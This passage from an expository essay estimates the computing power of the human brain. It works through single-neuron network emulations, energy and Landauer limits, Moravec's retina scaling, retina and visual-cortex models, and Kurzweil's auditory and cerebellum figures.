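David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured this complexity by finding out how large an artificial network had to be to imitate one neuron. They sent random spikes to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large neuron from layer 5 of the rat cortex, then trained networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs. Small networks did badly, but one with seven layers of 128 units each accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. It also scored 0.991 on a standard measure of how well it distinguished milliseconds with a spike from those without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the model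 neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith worked out how much arithmetic the seven-layer network does. Each millisecond, the first layer combines 1,278 inputs over the last 35 milliseconds, and the other six layers process the results:

1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiplications

6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiplications

Each multiplication comes with an addition, and a second has 1,000 milliseconds, so imitating one neuron takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Imitating 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, more than a million times his best guess for the brain.

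More than 60% of this arithmetic is in the first layer, which processes every input whether or not a spike has arrived. A network with only one hidden layer would still need all of that first-layer arithmetic if it took in the same 35 milliseconds of input. The number of layers, the result people usually repeat, is therefore a poor guide to the number of FLOP.

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, used the method to compare species. Beniaguev was one of the team, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in 2026. They built computer models of 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal neurons, the main type of cell in the cortex, with three from each of four layers. They adjusted the inputs so that every model fired about once a second, since otherwise some might have been harder to predict just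 because they were busier. Then they trained a network of one fixed size, with three layers, on each neuron in turn, and turned its prediction score into a "functional complexity index":

index = log10(1,000 × (1 − score)) / log10(1,000 × (1 − 0.9))

The index is 0 when the network scores 0.999 and 1 when it scores 0.9. The rat neurons averaged 0.22 and the human ones 0.38. The team released the individual scores with the trained networks in Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*. The scores were about 0.997 to 0.998 for rats and 0.993 to 0.996 for humans, so the network fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much on the human neurons.

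Size was a large part of the reason, as the total area of a neuron's dendrites accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. Synapses mattered too, because the human models had stronger NMDA currents that rose more steeply with voltage. Giving every neuron rat synapses narrowed the gap between the species but did not close it. Giving rat synapses only the human steepness, or human synapses only the rat steepness, had little effect, so the synapses' contribution seems to depend on strength and steepness together.

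The synapse result depends on measurements that other researchers dispute. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found that human neurons produce fewer NMDA spikes than rodent ones, apparently because human dendrites are wider. Aizenbud and colleagues also left out the sodium and calcium channels found in real dendrites because they lacked well-tested models. The size of the index depends on the network they chose, though the neurons ranked in much the same order when they tried networks with two or seven layers.

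None of this gives a new figure in FLOP. The networks imitating the 24 neurons were all the same size, so each takes the same amount of arithmetic to run, whether the neuron is from a rat or a human. The human neurons were harder to fit, but the index does not measure how much larger a network would need to be to fit them as well as the rat neurons.

### From one neuron to a whole brain

Results like these raise the estimate for the brain only if it had assumed that point neurons would be enough. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* describes neurons as deep networks with five to eight layers and concludes that, if this is right, simulating the brain biologically would take "staggeringly large computational resources". But the same article points out that the networks need less computing than the equations they replace, of which a detailed model has thousands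 for each neuron. Beniaguev's network therefore saves computing for anyone who had planned to solve those equations.

There are several reasons to think that 2 × 10^21 is too high. Beniaguev and colleagues called their network an upper bound and expected that a smaller one might work. They also trained it to predict both the voltage and the timing of individual spikes, and the brain's tasks may not require that much precision in either. Multiplying by 10^11 treats every neuron as a large cortical one, but roughly four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells with a few short dendrites. For the roughly 16 billion neurons of the cortex alone, the figure would be about 3 × 10^20.

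More fundamentally, needing a big computer to predict something does not mean that the thing could perform the computer's tasks. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't replace one. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested trying to teach a living neuron a task that a network of this size can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very good evidence that single neurons do far more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that it would work.

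Other work suggests that fairly simple models capture much of what dendrites do. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues imitated a detailed model neuron with a two-layer network, in which each branch transforms the sum of its own inputs before passing it on. The network explained 94% of the variation in the neuron's output, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. They predicted something coarser than the millisecond-by-millisecond voltage, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

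The shape of a dendrite also limits how much computation it can require. Inputs combine where branches meet, and a tree can't have more of these junctions than inputs. Carlsmith gives an example, based on a suggestion by his adviser Dario Amodei, of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, where an addition takes 1 FLOP and a nonlinear step takes 10. A point neuron needs 1,010 FLOP to process its inputs once. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, raises that to 1,120. Even with a separate branch for every input, the increase would be only about elevenfold.

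This argument is weaker if the program processes synapses only when spikes arrive. The branches might still need updating every millisecond, which would then account for nearly all of the computation. With 1,000 branches per neuron and 10 FLOP per update, the whole brain would need about 10^18 FLOP/s, ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. But most of the simple models Carlsmith found had far fewer branches, and several experts told him that a handful would probably be enough.

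Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had already estimated about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain in a 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*. He compared signalling inside a neuron, including the spikes in its dendrites, to the operations of a convolutional network, the kind of program then used to recognise images. He used the result to argue that forecasters such as Kurzweil were far too optimistic. His figure has the same weakness as the one from Beniaguev's network, because every biological process he included adds operations, whether or not the brain needs it to see or talk. The similarity of the two figures does little to confirm either, since both include the arithmetic for imitating dendrites across the whole brain.

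Simple models sometimes miss things that matter. About 30 neurons in the stomach of a crab or lobster produce the rhythm that drives the stomach's muscles. Modellers can reproduce this rhythm with one compartment per cell, even with very different settings for the cells and synapses. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that the biological details help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't do.

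Neurons also communicate in ways that a count of chemical synapses leaves out. Some have direct electrical connections, which one expert suggested updating at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each connection would need about a thousand times as many updates as a synapse that receives one spike a second, so these connections could add noticeably to the total even if they are rare. The brain also has about as many glial cells as neurons, and some of them respond to activity at synapses. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which Carlsmith took as a sign that glia do less of the processing.

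### What the brain's energy can pay for

Energy gives a way to limit the estimate without settling which details matter. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, asked how far nerve impulses could travel on the power the brain has. He considered axons with an insulating sheath that has gaps about a millimetre apart. An impulse jumps from one gap to the next, and each time the membrane discharges and the cell has to charge it again, like a small capacitor. With a capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads and a change of 0.11 volts, one jump takes

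½ × 0.11² × 9 × 10^-13 ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

Merkle put the brain's power at 25 watts and assumed that 10 watts were available for computing. Dividing 10 watts by the energy of a jump gives 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he reasoned that a person can recognise a picture in a tenth of a second, long enough for a signal to travel about 100 millimetres and cross at most 100 synapses. This is about one synapse per millimetre, which gives about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations a second. He also considered estimates based on the number of synapses and on the retina, and concluded that the brain does between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second.

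The conversion from jumps to synapses is the doubtful part of Merkle's calculation, because he counted the synapses that a signal crosses one after another. An axon branches, so one impulse can reach thousands of synapses on different cells, and the number of synapses per millimetre of axon could be much higher than one. His calculation also sets a limit only on the traffic between neurons, not on the computation a dendrite does with each input.

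A more general limit comes from physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. This applies to any device, whatever its parts. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

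20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

The brain probably erases far fewer bits than its energy supply would allow. Moving a nerve impulse one millimetre takes nearly two million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, according to Merkle's figures.

Using this as a ceiling on FLOP/s assumes that the brain's work takes no more than one FLOP for each bit it erases. Ordinary computers erase much more than one bit per FLOP. If a computer adds two 32-bit numbers and keeps only the 32-bit answer, it loses about 32 bits, so at Landauer's limit 20 watts would power only about 2 × 10^20 additions a second. On the other hand, a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything by keeping enough information to run its steps backwards, in which case Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for a FLOP. A single physical process may also do what takes a digital computer many FLOP. The ceiling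 is therefore not strict. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method airtight, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain's performance takes more FLOP/s than the method allows. Some of the experts he asked were quite confident of this, and his other methods gave lower numbers, which is why he gave such a low probability to figures above 10^21 FLOP/s.

At one FLOP per erased bit, levels 3 and 4 of the roadmap are far below the ceiling, as is Kurzweil's 10^19. Level 5 is slightly above the ceiling at the published figure of 10^22, but below it at the corrected 10^21. Level 6 is about 1,400 times the ceiling, and level 9 is more than 100 million times. The figures from Dettmers and from Beniaguev's network are just under it. At 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, though, the brain would have enough energy to erase only three or four bits per FLOP, even if it worked as efficiently as physics allows. Neurons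 use far more energy than this minimum, so the brain's tasks seem unlikely to require that much arithmetic.

An emulation could still require more computing than this ceiling allows. The ceiling applies to the brain's own computing, while an emulation also uses FLOP to simulate the material that does the computing. A 300-millilitre glass of water contains about 10^25 molecules, as many as Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for the brain at level 10. By their formula, simulating the water molecule by molecule would take 10^43 FLOP/s, although the water uses no power and computes nothing useful. Much of the arithmetic at levels 6 to 10 may likewise go into simulating material rather than reproducing the brain's computing. The computer also isn't limited to the brain's 20 watts, so Landauer's principle doesn't prevent an emulation from doing far more arithmetic than the brain's own energy would allow.

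Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to need finer detail than later ones, because their builders wouldn't yet know which details they could safely leave out. They suggested building a model with as much detail as possible, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour changed noticeably. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that it was still unresolved which details are necessary. They recommend starting with worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers could record the activity, wiring and molecules of the same animal and check a model against all three.

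## Scaling up from the retina and other parts of vision

Counting synapses gives the right answer only if the person counting knows which details of a neuron matter. Another way of estimating doesn't require this. It starts from a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer program can already do, and multiplies the program's computing requirement by how much larger the brain is:

FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s for the program × (size of the brain ÷ size of the piece)

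Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It estimates the computing needed for functional replication, not emulation. It assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing for its size as the part being scaled up, and that someone could write equally efficient programs for all of it.

### Moravec's calculation

Hans Moravec worked on robots that found their way with cameras, and in the early 1970s he realised that his computers were far too slow for even simple vision. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he first estimated the brain's computing needs by counting switching operations, which gave about 10^12 a second. In the mid-1980s he made a new estimate based on the retina, because robot vision programs already did some of the same work.

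The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of other cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that each ganglion cell reports on one small patch of the image, signalling either an edge, where the brightness changes from one point to the next, or movement. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one or the other. He had the program repeat this ten times a second, roughly the rate at which people stop being able to tell separate images apart:

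10^6 ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 a second = 10^9 instructions per second

The rate could be higher, since people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Merkle made a similar calculation with 100 updates a second and got 10^10.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec multiplied the retina's 10^9 by 10,000 and got 10^13 for the whole brain. He later said he had scaled by the number of neurons, but the brain's 100 billion neurons are only 1,000 times the retina's 100 million. He put the ratio by volume at 100,000. The factor of 10,000 was probably a compromise between the two ratios, since he wrote in 1988 that the retina's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average.

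Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he scaled by volume alone:

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

The tenfold increase came entirely from the new ratio, as his figure for the retina had not changed.

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate. Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of an ordinary computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second. That is about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Values of 1/3 or 1/300 would have sounded about as plausible, and those would fit a brain equivalent to a computer running 10^13 or 10^15 instructions a second.

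His estimate allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. In a later comment for Edge, he wrote that representing every neuron would take more computing, maybe a lot more, but that programmers wouldn't have to find an efficient method for each of the brain's jobs.

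### How much larger is the brain?

The answer depends heavily on how one measures size. Carlsmith collected ratios of brain to retina that run from 1,000 to 1,000,000:

- By number of neurons, the brain is 1,000 to 10,000 times as large. The higher figure leaves out the retina's light-sensitive cells, which are most of its neurons.
- By energy use, it is about 4,000 times as large.
- By mass or volume, it is 4,000 to 100,000 times as large.
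- By number of synapses, it is 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as large, if the retina has about a billion synapses. Carlsmith wasn't sure where that count came from.

With Moravec's 10^9 for the retina, these ratios put the brain anywhere from 10^12 to 10^15.

The range for mass and volume is surprisingly wide, given how easy they are to measure. Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, while Rahul Sarpeshkar calculated 0.4 grams from an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres. Neither figure can be right. An adult's eye is about 24 millimetres across, so its entire surface is only about 1,800 square millimetres, of which the retina covers roughly 1,100. At Sarpeshkar's thickness, the retina's volume is about 180 cubic millimetres, and the brain is a little over 8,000 times as large. With this ratio, Moravec's 1998 estimate would have been just under 10^13, close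 to his 1988 estimate.

Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the roadmap for brain emulation, objected to Moravec's use of volume in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), arguing that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure for their volumes to be comparable. He preferred to count neurons and put the brain-to-retina ratio at 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's 10^14 might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but Sandberg's own ratio implies that the figure is too large by that much.

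Moravec replied that two small neurons use about as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favor the most computing per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. One neuron with thousands of synapses might do the work of dozens with only a few each. This is a reasonable argument against scaling by neuron count, but a weaker one for scaling by volume, because much of the brain's volume is long-distance wiring, which the retina needs little of.

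### Whether the retina is typical

Sandberg's more serious objection was that the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. It is highly optimised for one job, and its cells have to lie in a flat sheet, whereas those of the cortex form a dense three-dimensional network. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would have used another brain structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He didn't know whether this made his estimate too high or too low. It could be too high because evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into most tissue, since vision matters so much to survival and the retina has to be so thin. It could also be too low, because tissue that doesn't have to let light through may have room for better designs.

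Carlsmith also notes that the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, that its neurons have fewer connections, and that signals mostly travel through it in one direction instead of circulating. None of these differences clearly shows that a gram of brain needs more FLOP/s than a gram of retina, though the retina's limited learning seemed especially important to him. Several retina researchers he spoke to were fairly comfortable with scaling up from the retina. One of them, Markus Meister, told him that nothing about the retina is particularly simplistic compared with other neural circuits.

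The estimate depends on the choice of task as well as the choice of tissue. Moravec put people's ability to do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second, so a comparison based on mental arithmetic would rank a pocket calculator above the whole brain. The retina is a better basis for comparison because natural selection has been improving vision for hundreds of millions of years but has not favored skill at long multiplication.

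The figure of 100 instructions was based on what robot vision programs needed at the time. A more efficient program would have lowered the estimate for the whole brain, so the estimate isn't a minimum, even if vision is a good basis for comparison.

### Newer models of the retina

Moravec's program reproduced only part of what the retina does. Some ganglion cells respond when an object moves differently from its background but stay silent when the whole scene moves, as it does whenever the eye turns. Others respond more strongly to approaching objects, or fire when a flash is missing from a regular series. In *The Standard Model of the Retina*, Meister (2025) counts about 40 types of ganglion cell, each with its own circuit.

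Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to predict what ganglion cells do when the eye sees natural scenes. Carlsmith worked out how much computation two of these networks need:

- Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, where the cells' own consistency would allow about 0.8. It needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell. Nearly all of that goes on the first layer, which processes the image and which all the cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only 2.24 × 10^10. That is about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for a million cells.
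- Batty and colleagues (2017) trained a two-layer network on primate cells, and it captured about 80% of the variation that a model could hope to explain. It needs about 10^5 FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds. Carlsmith assumed a separate network for each cell, which makes about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell and 10^14 for the retina.

These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. Scaled up to the brain, they give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, mostly above the 10^13 to 10^17 that Carlsmith got by counting synapses and neurons. He took this as only weak evidence that the brain needs that much computation. The computation per cell depends on how many cells share a network, and he had no good way to choose that number. If only ten salamander cells shared the first layer, the estimate would be 200 times higher. The researchers had also built their networks to predict well, without trying to minimize computation.

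Another difference is that the networks predict the activity of particular cells, while Moravec's program only had to find edges and movement. Carlsmith points out that EfficientNet-B2, a program that recognises objects in photographs, needs only about 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. That is half as much as the salamander network needs, although EfficientNet-B2 takes in about 60 times as many numbers per image. On the other hand, the networks handled only small black-and-white images from a narrow set of scenes, and didn't adjust to changes in lighting as an eye does.

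Meister's standard model is a much simpler alternative. In its basic form, it has two steps. Each bipolar cell, in the layer before the ganglion cells, adds up the brightness of nearby points over the recent past, with a weight for each point and moment. The result passes through a simple nonlinear function, which typically blocks negative values, and each ganglion cell then adds up the outputs of many bipolar cells:

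ganglion cell = sum of [weight × N(bipolar cell)]

where N is the nonlinear function. According to Meister, this model explains most of what researchers have found the retina doing, if they choose suitable weights and add inhibition from other cells where necessary.

One can make a rough estimate of what this model would cost for a whole human retina. Suppose there are 10 million bipolar cells, and each combines 100 points of the image and then 30 moments, 10 milliseconds apart. Each of the million ganglion cells adds up 500 bipolar cells, and everything updates 100 times a second. Counting a multiplication and an addition for every weight:

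10^7 × (100 + 30) × 2 × 100 = 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s for the bipolar cells

10^6 × 500 × 2 × 100 = 10^11 FLOP/s for the ganglion cells

The total is about 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, 400 times Moravec's figure, because this estimate uses ten times as many updates and about 36 times as much arithmetic per update. The assumptions are only guesses. For instance, if the pattern of weights across the image changes from one moment to the next, each bipolar cell has to process 3,000 combinations of point and moment instead of 130 weights, and the total rises to about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

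The table scales up all four figures for the retina. The two neural networks are in the last columns.

| Ratio used | Brain ÷ retina | Moravec (10^9) | Standard model (4 × 10^11) | Salamander network (10^13) | Primate network (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
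| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 to 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The standard model may be too simple for everyday vision. According to Virgili and Marre's *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), two-layer models of this kind predict responses to still photographs well, but moving natural scenes seem to require at least three layers. A third layer wouldn't in itself require much more computation. Most of the difference in computation between the standard model and the neural networks comes from how large the layers are and how many cells share them.

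Virgili and Marre also warn that a network can predict the retina's responses well by a method quite different from the retina's. One deep network correctly predicted how ganglion cells respond to a missing flash, and its inner workings suggested that the response came from several kinds of bipolar cell with different timing. Later work traced the correct timing to an inhibitory cell whose synapses weaken with use. A network that works differently from the retina may also use far more arithmetic than the job requires.

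### Image recognition and the visual cortex

The visual cortex is a more natural starting point than the retina because it is much more like the rest of the cortex. Some units in networks that classify photographs respond to edges at particular angles, as do many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In one experiment with monkeys, a model built on an image classifier explained about half of the variation in V1 activity that the images could account for.

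Carlsmith based his estimate on EfficientNet-B2, which needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. Its top five labels for a photograph included the right one 95% of the time, about as often as a person's five guesses did. People can recognise about ten images a second, and running the network at that rate would take 10^10 FLOP/s. He estimated that the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons and that V1 has 0.3 to 3%.

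Carlsmith had to guess two more numbers. One was the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes into this kind of recognition. The other was how much larger the network would have to be to match a person's performance. People know far more than the 1,000 categories in the test, and the networks of the time often failed on photographs unlike those in their training. A network that generalised better needed about 100 times the computation. He admitted that he had chosen his highest factor, 1,000, arbitrarily.

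| Case | Share of capacity used for recognition | Share of the whole brain | Increase in network size | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1 to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle case, for example, the enlarged network needs 10^12 FLOP/s, and dividing by 0.01 to 0.1% gives 10^15 to 10^16.

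The share of capacity is the weakest part of the calculation. Better measurements might not help, because the visual cortex may have no separate portion that does what an image classifier does, a problem Carlsmith raises. Neurons in V1 also respond to an animal's movements and to where it thinks it is, and visual input explains only part of their activity. In the monkey experiment, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in activity for only about half of the neurons.

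The choice of program also makes a large difference. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in a picture instead of giving the picture one label, needs about 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith gave the estimates from vision little weight, but thought they were some evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 was not much too low.

Researchers have since trained networks on much larger recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 network that predicts the activity of 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Wang and colleagues trained it on 900 minutes of recordings made while the mice watched films, and gave it the animals' pupil positions and running speeds as well as the images. A human brain has about 1.3 million times as many neurons as they recorded. Scaling up by that ratio would give 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain if the network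 ran on about 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what EfficientNet-B2 uses. But as with the salamander network, this way of scaling is flawed because all the neurons share one large core, so recording from more of them would lower the computation per neuron and therefore the estimate for the brain.

The mouse network may not work the same way as the cortex, either. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) compared how the network's units and the mouse's neurons respond over time, and found that the network processes images differently even though it predicts the neurons' responses reasonably well. This difference matters less for the functional method than it would for an emulation.

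According to AI Impacts, Eric Drexler applied the method to tasks outside vision and concluded that the brain's basic functions need less than 10^15 FLOP/s. For translation, he started with a Google system that used about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. He assumed that the same work would take up 1% of a human brain, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. As with the visual cortex, the estimate depends on a share that nobody has measured. If translation took up 0.01% of the brain, the estimate would be 10^15 FLOP/s.

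## What it costs to replicate hearing

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from a program that works out where sounds come from. The result was part of his case for 10^16 calculations per second. Hearing suits such a calculation because neuroscientists know a lot about its early stages. Engineers have also since written programs for several of its tasks, from imitating the ear to transcribing speech, so the estimate can be compared with the computing those programs need.

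### From the ear to the cortex

Sound enters the cochlea, a coiled tube of fluid in the inner ear, and moves a membrane inside it. High notes move the membrane most near the entrance and low notes near the far end, so the cochlea separates a sound into its frequencies. Outer hair cells along the membrane amplify its movement when a sound is quiet, and inner hair cells turn the movement into signals for the auditory nerve, which has about 30,000 fibres.

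The auditory nerve leads to the cochlear nucleus in the brainstem, where several types of cell process the same signal in parallel. Some measure the energy at each frequency, some respond to sudden onsets, and others detect sharp changes in energy between neighbouring frequencies. The superior olive, also in the brainstem, then compares the signals from the two ears. Its medial part compares arrival times, which differ by at most about 0.7 milliseconds in people. Its lateral part compares sound levels, which differ because the head blocks some of the sound on its way to the far ear. This difference can reach 20 decibels at high frequencies, according to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture.

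Both parts send their results to the inferior colliculus in the midbrain, which combines them with other information about the sound. From there, signals pass through the thalamus to the auditory cortex, which is important for recognising words, voices and melodies. The number of cells rises along the way from about 3,000 at the cochlea to 30,000, then 500,000, and then 10 million at the cortex, according to the course slides by Cariani, Oxenham and Tramo in *The Auditory System*.

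### Watts's model

The engineer Lloyd Watts began building software models of this pathway in 1998. Watts (2007), in *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, describes building the components one at a time and checking each with the neuroscientists who had done the original research, eight of whom helped him. By 2002 he had shown programs that did the following in real time:

- separate a sound into frequencies, as the cochlea does
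- measure the differences in arrival time and level between two microphones
- draw correlograms, which show how regularly the signal repeats at each frequency
- find the pitches of several voices or instruments at once.

These programs ran on personal computers with processors of about 1 GHz, or a billion clock cycles a second. Watts (2012), in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, adds that the 1.4 GHz machines of 2003 could run the processes at close to biological resolution, but only "in isolation". By 2011 he could run models of more advanced stages simultaneously on 2 GHz machines that handled eight streams of instructions at once. He still expected to spend the next decade discovering and implementing much of the rest.

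Kurzweil described the model in broader terms. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) he credited Watts with a detailed mathematical model of "about fifteen regions" of the auditory system, all running in software. Kurzweil (2006) called them "15 regions of the auditory cortex", and Kurzweil (2007) gave the number as 12. Most of these regions are outside the cortex. The list in his 2005 book has 16 entries, nearly all in the ear, brainstem and midbrain, and the whole auditory cortex is one entry. The parts Watts had running by 2002 also correspond mainly to the early stages of auditory processing.

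Kurzweil reported that the model performed very similarly to human listeners in psychoacoustic tests, which measure how people perceive controlled sounds. He also described it picking out one voice from a particular place in a noisy scene. But he gave no scores, so it is hard to tell how close the match was or how many kinds of test it covered. He accepted that the results didn't prove the models were perfect.

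Watts founded a company, Audience, to develop the work, and it eventually turned to removing background noise from mobile phone calls. Its product grouped sounds by pitch, timing and location, as people seem to, but it didn't use spikes, and it had to turn the separated voice back into audio, which the brain doesn't need to do. Watts had expected the heavy computing to require special chips, but when the product reached the market in 2006, customers accepted both chips and ordinary software, choosing mostly by how the product fitted into a phone. In the same account, he thought a realistic model of the whole pathway might be complete between 2015 and 2020.

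### From locating sounds to a whole brain

In 2005 Kurzweil gave Watts's estimate that locating sounds as well as a person does would take 10^11 cps. He assigned this work to regions of the auditory cortex with at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and divided:

10^11 ÷ 0.001 = 10^14 cps

The starting figure of 10^11 operations a second is an estimate of what human-level performance would take, not a measurement of Watts's software. A 1.4 GHz processor of that time could do about four operations per cycle at best, or roughly 6 × 10^9 a second, so the 2003 demonstrations must have used much less than 10^11. Kurzweil, who disclosed that he was an adviser to Audience, didn't explain how Watts arrived at the figure.

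The estimate looks low beside his own earlier way of counting. If 0.1% of the brain is 10^8 neurons, his 1999 method of counting connections gives

10^8 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 a second = 2 × 10^13 calculations per second

which is 200 times Watts's figure. This is the strongest numerical support for the claim that copying a brain region's function takes far less computing than its neurons and synapses suggest. However, all of the difference comes from the rate of 200 a second, since 10^8 neurons with 10^3 connections each have 10^11 connections, and Watts's figure allows each of them one calculation a second. At the average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second that Carlsmith used, with one operation per spike, the count falls to between 10^10 and 10^11, no higher than Watts's estimate.

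Neurons in the auditory nerve and brainstem often fire much faster than that average, some more than 100 times a second, so a comparison based on the early stages could fairly use a higher rate. But Kurzweil placed his 10^8 neurons in the cortex, where the low average is more realistic. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that functional replication needs 200 times less computation than a careful count of synapses would suggest.

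The 0.1% is also doubtful, because much of the work of locating sounds takes place before signals reach the cortex. If the relevant part of the brain is the 500,000 neurons that Cariani and colleagues list at an earlier stage, the same 10^11 cps scales up very differently:

10^11 × (10^11 ÷ 500,000) = 2 × 10^16 cps

With their 10 million for the cortex, the estimate for the brain is 10^15. But Kurzweil wrote "at least" 0.1%, and a larger share would put the brain below 10^14. As with vision, there may be no correct share.

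### The cerebellum and the choice of 10^16

Kurzweil's highest functional figure came from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. At the University of Texas, Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and colleagues had simulated a small piece of it, with 10,000 granule cells, about 1,400 other cells and 300,000 synapses. Kurzweil put the computing at 10^8 cps, or 10^4 per neuron:

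10^4 cps × 10^11 neurons = 10^15 cps

The researchers tested the simulation on a classic learning task in which a person or animal repeatedly hears a tone together with a puff of air to the eye. After 100 to 200 trials, the subject blinks at the tone alone. The response fades if the tone keeps coming without the puff. The simulation behaved in much the same way after the researchers adjusted various settings. Removing parts of it had effects similar to those of damaging the same parts in rabbits.

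This is good evidence that the model captured something about the cerebellum, but it is not really a functional estimate. The program simulated individual cells and synapses, so scaling it up is closer to counting neurons than to Watts's approach. It also had only about 26 synapses per neuron, while Kurzweil allowed 1,000 for the brain. If computing grows with the number of synapses instead, his other figures give

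10^8 ÷ 300,000 × 10^14 synapses ≈ 3 × 10^16 cps

Real Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellum's cortex, each receive up to about 200,000 inputs. The simulation had 20 simulated Purkinje cells and only 10,000 granule cells to supply most of their inputs, so each had far fewer inputs to process than a real one. Kurzweil acknowledged that the simulation had far fewer neurons than the cerebellum and said it could "easily be scaled up".

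Kurzweil's third estimate was 10^14, from Moravec's work on the retina. He argued that the similar answers supported one another. They are similar partly because he scaled the retina by weight and the other two by number of neurons. If he had scaled all three by neurons, the retina estimate would have been 10^12 to 10^13, and the three would have spanned two or three orders of magnitude instead of one.

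His three figures ranged from 10^14 to 10^15, but he adopted 10^16 as a more conservative number because efforts to work out how the brain functions were still at an early stage. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, uses 10^16 for functional simulation of all regions of the brain. The added margin brought him back to within a factor of two of his 1999 count, so he made little use of the savings he believed functional models had revealed. The margin was also just large enough to cover most of the problems above.

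### How cheap is a cochlea?

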